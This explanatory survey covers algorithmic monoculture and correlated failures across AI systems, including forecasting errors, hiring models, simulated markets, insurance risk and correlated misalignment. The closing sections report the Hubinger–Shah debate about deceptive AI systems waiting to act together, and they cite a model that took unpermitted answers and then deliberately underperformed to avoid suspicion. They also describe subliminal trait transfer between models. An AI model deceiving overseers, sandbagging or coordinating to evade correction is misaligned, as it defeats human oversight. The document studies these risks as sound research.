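A simple change to the prompt can also reduce some of the similarity. On 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the classifiable metaphors. Telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, cut that share to about 35 per cent, although the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

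### Forecasts that miss together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Earlier research usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

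This comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts had nothing in common. If two people independently made random forecasts between 10 and 90 per cent, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.82. The three models did better than random, but a fair test would compare their errors with those of human forecasters, calculated in the same way on the same questions.

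All three models overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models could also resemble each other internally. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation. Two networks use different numbers for the same picture, so researchers compare how each network relates pictures to one another, such as whether both place a terrier close to a spaniel and far from a bus.

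In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from text and another from images. They called this the **Platonic representation hypothesis**, after Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of a more fundamental reality. If the hypothesis is right, developers who never copied each other could still end up with similar models.

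Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger networks get higher similarity scores by chance:

- Their representations are longer lists of numbers, which produce more accidental resemblance unless researchers also test more inputs.
- They have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 20 layers each give 400 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600, so there are more chances of a lucky match.

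To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions. Any similarity that remained was due to chance, so they counted only scores above that level. The trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Corrections can also raise similarity scores. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that Koepke and colleagues found much lower similarity with larger samples and several captions for each image. But it also argues that image and text models look less alike than they are because a single caption leaves out much of what is in a picture and adds details that are not in it.

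*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more philosophical objection that reality is not itself a representation, so networks can't converge on it in the way they can converge on each other. This objection is more about how to interpret the similarity between networks than whether it exists.

The surviving result is fairly weak evidence that models behave alike in ways that matter for safety. Two models could both represent "poison" and "toxin" as similar and still respond very differently to a request for a poison, because their developers fine-tuned them differently.

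### What could make models alike

The most obvious cause is overlapping training data. Developers all use large parts of the public web, so if thousands of pages repeat the same mistake, every model may learn it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors do. This hints that the models absorbed human biases from their training data, but the comparison covers only five subject areas.

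Models may also be alike because developers use similar methods. Most language models have the same general design, called a transformer, and developers train them in similar stages. The higher agreement between Hugging Face models with a shared architecture fits this explanation. However, open-weight models with the same architecture often descend from the same base model, which could be the cause instead.

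Distillation can pass on a teacher model's mistakes along with its abilities. A model can also learn to write like another developer's chatbot by accident, if its training data includes chatbot answers that people posted online. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the similarities they found, but outsiders can't check it because developers keep their training data secret.

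Human feedback may make the models even more alike. If raters at different companies have similar tastes, fine-tuning on their ratings may lead those companies' models to stop giving the same unusual answers. Developers often train a second model to predict these ratings, and Jiang and colleagues found that such models match human ratings less well when people consider the answers about equally good. Training could therefore favour one good answer over others that people rate about as highly. Earlier studies have linked feedback training to less variety in a single model's answers, but that doesn't show that rival models give the same answers.

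Finally, models may agree because they are right. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini agents in a simulated freight market all had the same favourite haulage company on the first day. The favourite depended on which companies were on offer, not on the model, so the agents may all have recognised the same good deal.

Kim and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of agreement by counting only wrong answers. That doesn't work if the leaderboard's answer key contains mistakes, because good models would all give the true answer and be counted as making the same error.

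None of these studies isolates a cause. Kim and colleagues tested whether models agree more when they are more accurate or share a developer or architecture, but those tests measure only associations. A better test would be to train several models from scratch, changing one thing at a time, such as the data. This would be extremely expensive with leading models, but small ones could provide a first answer.

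### Whether competition makes models differ

Competition among users, such as the two advertising agencies described earlier, encourages variety. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Manish Raghavan still expects less variety than would be best, and a simple case shows why.

Suppose two designers each use AI to make a poster. A thousand customers want a picture of the sea and 600 want mountains. If both designers make the same picture, they split the customers who want it equally. Neither knows what the other will do, so each chooses the sea with some probability. When both use 87.5 per cent, neither can gain by changing. They would serve the most customers in total at 62.5 per cent. The designers choose the sea too often because neither counts the customers they take from the other. With a third designer, the probability falls to about 73 per cent, so more competition produces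 more variety.

Raghavan tested the theory by having language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The best model varied with the number of players. Changing the model altered the answers much more than rewording the request did, so models differ to some extent. He concludes that competition will probably prevent lasting uniformity.

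That conclusion is less certain when other companies choose the models on users' behalf. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that each select one model and compete for users. In one of their examples, there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users, and each user goes to the platform that serves them best:

| Model | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
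|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

If only models 1 and 2 exist, the two platforms pick different ones, and average quality for users is 0.85. When model 3 is added, both platforms switch to it, which leaves users with less variety and lowers average quality to 0.84.

An AI agent may also fail to differ from others even when it has a reason to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some could answer freely, some were offered a reward for matching another player, and some were offered one for differing. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

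| Players | Free choice | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the reward, but they still matched more often than people did. Many wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, then chose the same obscure thing as the other player. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93 per cent of the time even when they were supposed to differ.

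Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, narrowed the gap with people but didn't close it. Telling the models to list up to 100 possible answers and then pick one at random worked better. Two different models then matched only 3 per cent of the time, and two copies of the same model 12 per cent. The models could therefore produce enough different answers, but they didn't spread their choices widely without specific instructions.

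Using different models removed most of the unwanted matches, which supports having several. But some pairs of models came from the same developer, so the figures don't show how much a second developer would help. The experiment also tests how existing models behave, while Raghavan's argument is about which models people would choose and developers would build over time.

### Allowing for hard questions

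A claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, the amount of agreement we would expect if the models were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that no single baseline is correct, and that the choice of baseline can decide the result. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, so the paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

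The simplest baseline uses only the models' overall accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so we would expect the same result, right or wrong, on 52 questions. Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard:

| Questions | Correct answers by each model | Same result expected | Same result observed |
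|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 45 (90%) | 41 | 42 |
| 50 hard | 15 (30%) | 29 | 32 |
| All 100, allowing for difficulty | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| All 100, ignoring difficulty | 60 | 52 | 74 |

The models have the same result on 22 more questions than expected if we ignore difficulty, but only 4 more if we account for it. The correlation between their errors is 0.46 across all the questions, but 0.11 among the easy ones and 0.14 among the hard ones.

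Jo and colleagues made a similar correction to the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated a difficulty for each possible answer to each question, which also accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the Helm models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, so similarity is most difficult to detect when all the available models share it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the models seemed almost unrelated. The correlation between them appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models, which did badly on different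 questions.

The result is clearer in the Hugging Face data, probably because the models come from a wider range of contributors. Even after the correction for difficulty, the models fell into two groups. These roughly matched who had made the models and which families they belonged to, but not differences in subject knowledge. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity among these models is real.

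Ballestero and colleagues' experiment compared models with people when naming a colour. This task isn't harder for some players than for others, so difficulty can't explain why the models' answers matched so often. The result still depends on which people take part, and the people in this experiment all lived in the United States.

The right baseline also depends on the decision. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes needs to know how often both are wrong, whatever the reason. In the example, both are wrong on 27 questions, compared with the 16 expected from their overall accuracy. A government deciding whether to fund another developer needs to know how many of those 27 questions a new model would get right. Many of them are hard for any model, so the government should account for difficulty before attributing the overlap to having too few developers.

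## How a shared fault causes many systems to fail together

Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to value the same house, and each valuation is typically off by $10,000. If the errors are unrelated, some valuations will be too high and others too low, so the average will be much more accurate than a typical valuation. If all the systems make the same mistake, the average will be just as wrong as each of them. Most real cases fall in between.

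### Why adding systems stops helping

Statisticians measure how widely errors spread by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Call the variance of one system's error σ², and the correlation between any two systems' errors *r*. The average of *N* systems has a variance of:

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] = (1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Inside the square brackets, the first term adds up the variances of the *N* systems, and the second adds up the covariances between pairs of systems. On the right-hand side, the first part shrinks as *N* grows. The second part, *r*σ², stays the same however many systems there are, so the total can't fall below it.

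We can also ask how many unrelated systems would give an equally accurate average. This effective number of independent systems is N/(1 + (N − 1)r). For the ten banks, with the variance of one system set to 1:

| Correlation | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total variance | Typical error of the average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | $3,200 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 | $6,100 | 2.7 |
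| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $10,000 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding ninety more banks would reduce the typical error only from $6,100 to $5,500, and the effective number could never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every system values houses $5,000 too high, the average will also be $5,000 too high.

Sometimes the average number of failures matters less than how often they happen together. Suppose ten hospitals each rely on an AI system that fails on one day in ten. On average, one hospital a day has a failure, however alike the systems are. The middle row of the next table shows the case where, on 30 per cent of days, something common to all the systems, such as an update, determines whether they all work or all fail. This gives a correlation of 0.3 between their failures.

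| Correlation | Days when all ten fail | Days when at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the hospitals can send patients to each other, the worst days are those when all ten fail, so using different systems is much safer. But if a failure at even one hospital would be a catastrophe, using ten different systems is more dangerous than using one equally reliable system in all ten.

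The risk that all ten systems fail together depends on what causes the correlation as well as how large it is. If the same correlation of 0.3 arose because some days were harder than others for every system, all ten could fail on only about 0.2 per cent of days.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

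A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose one candidate would be worth $100,000 more to a firm than any of the others, who are all equally good. A recruiter ranks her first half the time, and the algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise she is so far down the list that neither firm would reach her. If the recruiters and the algorithm make their mistakes independently, each firm can expect to gain:

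| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $35,000 | $52,500 |
| **Firm uses its own recruiter** | $32,500 | $37,500 |

Each firm gains more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then expects $35,000, instead of the $37,500 it would expect if both had kept their recruiters. With two recruiters, the firms miss the best candidate only if both recruiters overlook her, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With the shared algorithm, they miss her 30 per cent of the time.

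Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, provided two conditions hold. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with its rival's ranking when the two are equally accurate. It must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Many common models of error meet both conditions.

The loss is often small, though. In one of their cases, with three candidates, the firms do about 4 per cent worse than they would with recruiters. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters (right more than 75 per cent of the time in the example above), both firms gain by sharing it. Sharing is harmless under some models of error, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

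*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) When any number of firms choose their own sources of advice, the best possible total is at most twice what they achieve by each pursuing its own interest. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a recruiter, and they would then find the best candidate 85 per cent of the time, about 1.2 times as often as with the algorithm alone.

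The proof compares the people the firms actually hire with those they would hire under the best arrangement. If other firms have already taken at least half the value of those better hires, the firms together already have at least half the best total. If not, firms could still get more than half by changing their source of advice. Since no firm can gain by changing, the firms must already have at least that much.

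This limit assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If there is no limit to how misleading sources can be, the loss can also be unlimited.

### AI traders in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading information did the most damage in its simulated markets. The researchers first tested whether language models make similar trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 invented situations, which varied in recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model traded on that gap, set that part of its behaviour aside, and compared the remaining behaviour across all 21 pairs of models.

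More capable models behaved more alike, whether capability meant scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning or people's preferences between answers. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference. Averaging over more and more models would reduce the variance from 0.021, for a single model, only to 0.010. By the formula above, that means a correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large number of such models would be worth only about two independent ones.

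There are reasons to be careful with these results:

- The behaviour that remained need not have been mistaken. Two good traders may both react sensibly to the same price trend, and this method would count that as correlation.
- The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 separate pieces of evidence.
- Apparently only three of the pairs shared a developer, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues, who compared far more models, did find that a shared developer made wrong answers somewhat more alike.

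Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. With each of the three AI models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as copies of that model replaced the random traders. The copies all acted on their information in the same way, which helped because the information was accurate.

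In the next experiment, every AI trader saw eight comments each round, all claiming that the value on its screen was 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the screen showed 120 and the price was 100, a trader who believed the comments would put the true value at between 92 and 96, and would sell an underpriced share. The more AI traders there were, the further the price moved from the true value. When all the traders were AIs, the average error was five to seven times as large as when all of them traded at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the models, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. When the comments were vague and mixed, all the models got the direction right every time.

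The result doesn't show how much of the damage came from sharing a model, because each market contained only one AI model and every copy read the same comments. A mixture of models might have been misled just as easily. Real markets also have many assets, and some traders would have made money by betting against the AI systems' mistake. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their market is highly simplified, and they don't know whether the result would hold in other fields.

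Their theory suggests how much mixing model families could help. It divides the variance into a part shared by models of the same family, a part from common surroundings such as the news, and a part specific to each trader. Suppose these account for 30, 20 and 50 per cent. Ten traders from one family share the first two parts, so their correlation is 0.5 and they are equivalent to 1.8 independent traders. Ten traders from ten different families share only the second part, so their correlation is 0.2 and they are equivalent to 3.6. Mixing families roughly doubles the effective number, but the common surroundings still keep it far below ten.

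### Why insurers and bank supervisors worry

Insurance works because customers usually have accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year that an AI agent costs them $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the agents use the same model and only fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

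The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and selling more policies makes it worse, because with 10,000 customers the bill would be $10 billion.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have an interest in the market growing. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so agreeable that it could reinforce users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later.

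Trout and colleagues also explain why one developer's failure might do less damage than its market share suggests. Each developer offers several model families with different weaknesses, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model stops responding, as in the cloud outages described earlier. It helps less when the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because someone has to notice the problem before switching.

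For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large failures at the model's developer and capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars. But more than 90 per cent of their exposure to AI agents is in older kinds of policy that neither mention AI nor charge for the risk. Nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models. The companies using the agents may not know what faults they share either, because developers often keep knowledge of a model's weaknesses to themselves for commercial reasons (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*).

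Bank supervisors have a similar concern, because a bank with thousands of loans can absorb a few bad ones but not a recession that makes many borrowers default together. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a shared foundation model as the same kind of common exposure. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but give only their own views. In their model of losses, adding agents cannot lower the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor, much like the floor in the variance formula.

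A widely used model is also a more attractive target for attackers. An attack that costs $1 million and earns $50,000 from each bank using the model would lose money if only ten banks used it, but would make a large profit if a thousand did.

Banks hold capital, a reserve of their own money, to cover unexpected losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing equivalent exists for harm that no amount of money can undo. Backups and monitoring can reduce ordinary losses, but in their view shared, irreversible losses can only be prevented, either by removing the dangerous ability from the agents or by limiting how many of them depend on one model.

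This conclusion is partly built into the model, which assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action. That assumption might not hold for a bank that requires a person to approve every large payment. The model's numbers are also illustrative, so they show how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is.

Nagaraj and Lee also warn that using different models isn't a complete solution. If agents copy each other more when markets are under stress, they may all sell at once even if no two of them share a model. A hijacked agent could also use ordinary language to persuade other agents to act badly, without breaking into their software.

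### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of sharing an algorithm. Their argument deserves attention partly because Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper. They focus on hiring, and on the extreme case where the algorithm makes the whole decision.

The most common objection to firms sharing a hiring algorithm is that every firm will reject the people the algorithm rates poorly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. A person rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list.

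A shared algorithm could still be more likely than several different ones to shut out a whole group, such as an ethnic minority, but this depends on the algorithms available. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will be shut out. If none of them does, a shared algorithm can't shut out a group, although several different algorithms together still could. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm is responsible.

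They also reject objections about people's control over their own prospects. A single algorithm may be easier to game, but when there are many, a company can still pick one and game it. Several algorithms give people more chances, but mostly benefit those who can afford to make more applications.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Several independent algorithms do choose better candidates than one shared algorithm that is no more accurate than each of them, but someone could combine the separate algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best with a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates, slightly worse with separate algorithms, and worst with an ordinary shared one. They admit that combining the algorithms may be impractical, because someone would have to collect all the data that the separate firms use.

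The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system may stop learning. If a good candidate does badly at first by chance, the system may never recommend her again and so never discover its mistake. If five separate systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving up on her, the chance that all five would do so is 1 in 100,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple choice between two options, that over a long enough period a shared system is more likely to misjudge which is better. They think the problem is less serious in practice, because large platforms deliberately try out options they are unsure about.

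This is a good defence of monoculture in hiring, and probably in lending and university admissions, where the number of places is roughly fixed and one firm can benefit from another's mistake. Many safety failures have no such offsetting benefit. If ten hospitals use the same model, all ten can miss the same disease, and a mistake at one doesn't make the others more likely to find it. Hedden and Raghavan say that medicine and criminal justice have a different structure and leave them for later work. They also mention that a farm with only one crop can lose its whole harvest, but none of the objections they examine is about a sudden shared failure.

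The argument that competition will limit the harm is also weaker for safety than for hiring. An employer that finds a talented person everyone else overlooked benefits by hiring her. A bank that chooses an unusual model makes a general collapse less likely, but most of the benefit goes to other banks, so it has too little reason to pay extra or accept a less capable model.

Combining several models is more promising, provided that different models exist. But if everyone used the same combination, a fault in the program that combined them would still affect everyone.

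### Training models whose errors overlap less

Companies may want models with different faults but have only one set of data to train them on. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several models trained on the same data can avoid failing on the same cases. That depends on whether the errors come from chance during training or from the data.

Many training methods involve random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. If one run in five produces a model that gets a particular case wrong, and the runs are independent, the models from three runs will all get it wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³).

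Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result. Let *q* be the chance that one run gets the case wrong, which must be below a half. Let *d* be the most that the answer can depend on the data, measured as the chance that the same random choices would give different answers with two different samples. Then the chance that *k* runs are all wrong is at most:

(2q + √d)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √d of possible samples. If *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.01, then for at least 90 per cent of samples, the chance that five runs are all wrong is at most 0.24 per cent.

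Training more models on the same data doesn't help when that data has a gap. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease. A sample of 1,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with it. If that happens, every model trained on the sample may miss the disease, however many models there are. With 5,000 patients, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this only more independent data can make a joint failure less likely.

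Another option is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. If a model trained on half the data has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a case, two models trained on separate halves have a 1 per cent chance of both failing on it. Each model may be less accurate than one trained on all the data, but Cohen and colleagues cite a result showing that, for some problems, the two are less likely to fail together than the single model is to fail. They therefore suggest splitting the data when a joint failure would be especially harmful.

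These results are purely theoretical and concern models that sort cases into two classes. They do not yet cover the common case where several companies fine-tune the same base model. Leading developers already train on much of the same public web, so some of their models' shared faults probably come from gaps in that data, which more training runs would not fill. Dividing the web between developers might make those faults less alike, but a developer that gave up half its data would probably have a weaker model to sell.

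## Whether misalignment would be shared across AI systems

A gap in shared training data can make different models miss the same disease. Different models might also learn the same wrong aim, which would be worse because a capable model would use its abilities to pursue it. A **correlated alignment failure** occurs when many AI systems pursue unintended goals at the same time because of a common cause. Whether having many AI systems makes people safer depends largely on how likely such a failure is.

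### Why advanced systems might be alike

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned, and to about the same degree. He thought the systems could share the same faults even if many organisations developed them gradually and none of those organisations was dominant.

He argues that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained the first advanced system will have enough to run many copies. Fine-tuning those copies for different jobs costs much less than training a new system for each job. He expects most other organisations to find it cheaper to buy or license the system than to build a rival. A few will build one anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, but they will copy the method that has already worked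 because a failed training run is so expensive.

Developers will also use early systems to help build later ones. If the first system is good at alignment work, its successors should be about as well aligned as it is. If it is misaligned and deceptive, it could influence their training so that they share its goals. Hubinger expected smaller, more reckless developers to catch up with the first system eventually, but thought that by then the leading systems would be too far ahead for the newcomers' systems to be a serious danger.

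Developments since then support parts of this. Thousands of companies build on a few models, and rival developers use similar methods. But several developers have paid to train leading models of their own instead of licensing someone else's.

Hubinger drew four consequences:

- Aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time, so people with aligned AI are unlikely to lose a contest with someone else's misaligned AI.
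- AI systems will find it easy to cooperate with one another, which makes conflict between them less likely.
- There will be fewer warning signs. A lone deceptive system might act too early and get caught, because it fears that its developer will replace it or that a rival will act first. Systems with the same goal can all wait, since any replacement would want the same thing. When they finally act together, people may be unable to recover.
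- The alignment of the first advanced system becomes critical, because developers can't count on correcting its faults in later ones.

### Alike in what respect?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people should always say what they expect to be alike across systems. He expected systems to have similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, because people would adapt them to different tasks. He also thought alignment depended heavily on fine-tuning. A hospital might reward a model for reassuring patients, while a bank might reward one for trading profits. The two models could then learn different wrong aims, even if they started from the same base model.

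Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do everything its owner needs. After that, fine-tuning only specifies which task to do. In his view, the system is either really trying to do the tasks people give it or has some other goal, and a little more training on medical records won't change that. This argument assumes that advanced systems will have fairly coherent goals that stay the same from job to job. Hubinger was unsure they would, and Shah disagreed with him about how likely it was.

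Shah also expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because he thought people would work to align all of them. In that case the similarity would be mostly good, whereas if Hubinger is right, the other systems will be only as well aligned as the one they copy.

Shah pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical systems could fight if each had a selfish goal, such as getting money into its own account. Hubinger expected AI systems to be much more alike than people are. He also thought that the most dangerous bargaining would be between aligned and misaligned systems, and that the two would seldom meet.

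They disagreed more about warnings. Shah said people might discover that AI systems are deceptive when a system tries to deceive someone and fails, when researchers demonstrate the problem, or when another AI system exposes it. He argued that similarity between systems makes only the last of these less likely, unless systems suddenly become much better at deception. People often deceive each other in small ways, without waiting until they can take over the world, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

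Another participant in the discussion compared misaligned systems to a mutinous crew that keeps quiet until it is strong enough to seize the ship. This can happen without a sudden jump in ability if the systems become good at hiding their intentions and judging their own strength before they are strong enough to win.

Hubinger and Shah also used "warning" in different senses. Hubinger meant real harm, such as the Chernobyl disaster, rather than a laboratory study of reactor meltdowns. Shah would count anything that could convince experts, including a deceptive model that its developer catches during training. Warnings of Shah's kind have already occurred. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic model that obtained correct answers it had no permission to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect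 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Ten systems with a 10 per cent chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who built the model of attack and defence times described earlier, argue that many powerful systems would be safer than one. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, by the law of large numbers, and humanity will have some powerful advocates. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions of AI systems, much as small countries join coalitions in international politics.

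The law of large numbers doesn't apply if all the systems share one fate. Someone who tosses a coin once and writes down the result a thousand times won't end up with about 500 heads. With ten systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is:

- 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, if their chances are independent;
- 10 per cent if all ten are aligned or misaligned together;
- about 38 per cent, halfway between, if we think those two cases are equally likely.

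The average number of aligned systems is one in every case, but with a shared fate, all ten are aligned a tenth of the time and none are otherwise. Adding systems helps only in the independent case, so even a thousand would raise the third figure only to 55 per cent. This limit is much like the lower limit on the average error of the ten banks.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that it may take a "critical mass" of aligned systems, rather than just one, to protect humanity. If each of ten systems is aligned or misaligned independently of the others, the chance of success is 65 per cent when one aligned system is enough, 26 per cent when two are needed, and 7 per cent when three are needed. The last figure is lower than the 10 per cent chance of success if all ten systems shared the same fate.

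### When one bad system is enough

Now suppose each system is 90 per cent likely to be aligned, but a single misaligned one could cause a disaster that the others can't prevent. The arithmetic is the same, with good and bad exchanged:

| Ten systems | Each 10% likely to be aligned: chance of at least one aligned system | Each 90% likely to be aligned: chance of at least one misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
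| Independent chances | 65% | 65% |
| Either case equally likely | 38% | 38% |
| One shared fate | 10% | 10% |

A high figure is good in the first column but means disaster in the second. Ten independent systems would each have to be 99 per cent likely to be aligned to bring their combined risk down to about 10 per cent.

Whether variety among AI systems helps depends on the danger. It helps when one aligned system can protect everyone, but hurts when a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, if a misaligned system is looking for flaws in banks' software, an aligned one may find them first, and every bank can install the repair. If a misaligned system helps someone release an engineered virus, aligned systems might design a vaccine within days, but factories would still need time to make it.

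Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that many powerful systems might fight each other for a long time, and that humanity could suffer like civilians in a war even if many of the systems were aligned. They accept that a high enough risk of lasting conflict would reverse their preference for several powers.

Nobody can measure how strongly misalignment in one future AI system would be correlated with misalignment in others, but researchers have studied two ways today's models could share a bad trait. One model can pass the trait to another through its output, or similar training can produce it in both.

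### Traits that spread through training data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says that it loves cats too.

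If misalignment can spread like this, developers can't stop it simply by removing harmful text from the training data. But Cloud and colleagues' explanation implies that it may not spread between models that began with different parameters. If teacher and student began with the same parameters, training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves the rest of its behaviour towards the teacher's. A student that began with different parameters would need different changes to produce the same numbers, and those changes need not have anything to do with cats.

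Several experiments support this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a liking for cats, dogs or tigers would pass between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for an ability. A Qwen model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a second copy of Qwen trained on those answers got better at counting letters by about 17 percentage points. However, a Nemotron model trained on a teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, hardly different from the 9.3 per cent of a comparison model.

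*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a more systematic study, found that the limit isn't absolute. It compared small models that differed in only some respects, and measured how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than every student in a comparison group taught by an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
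|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
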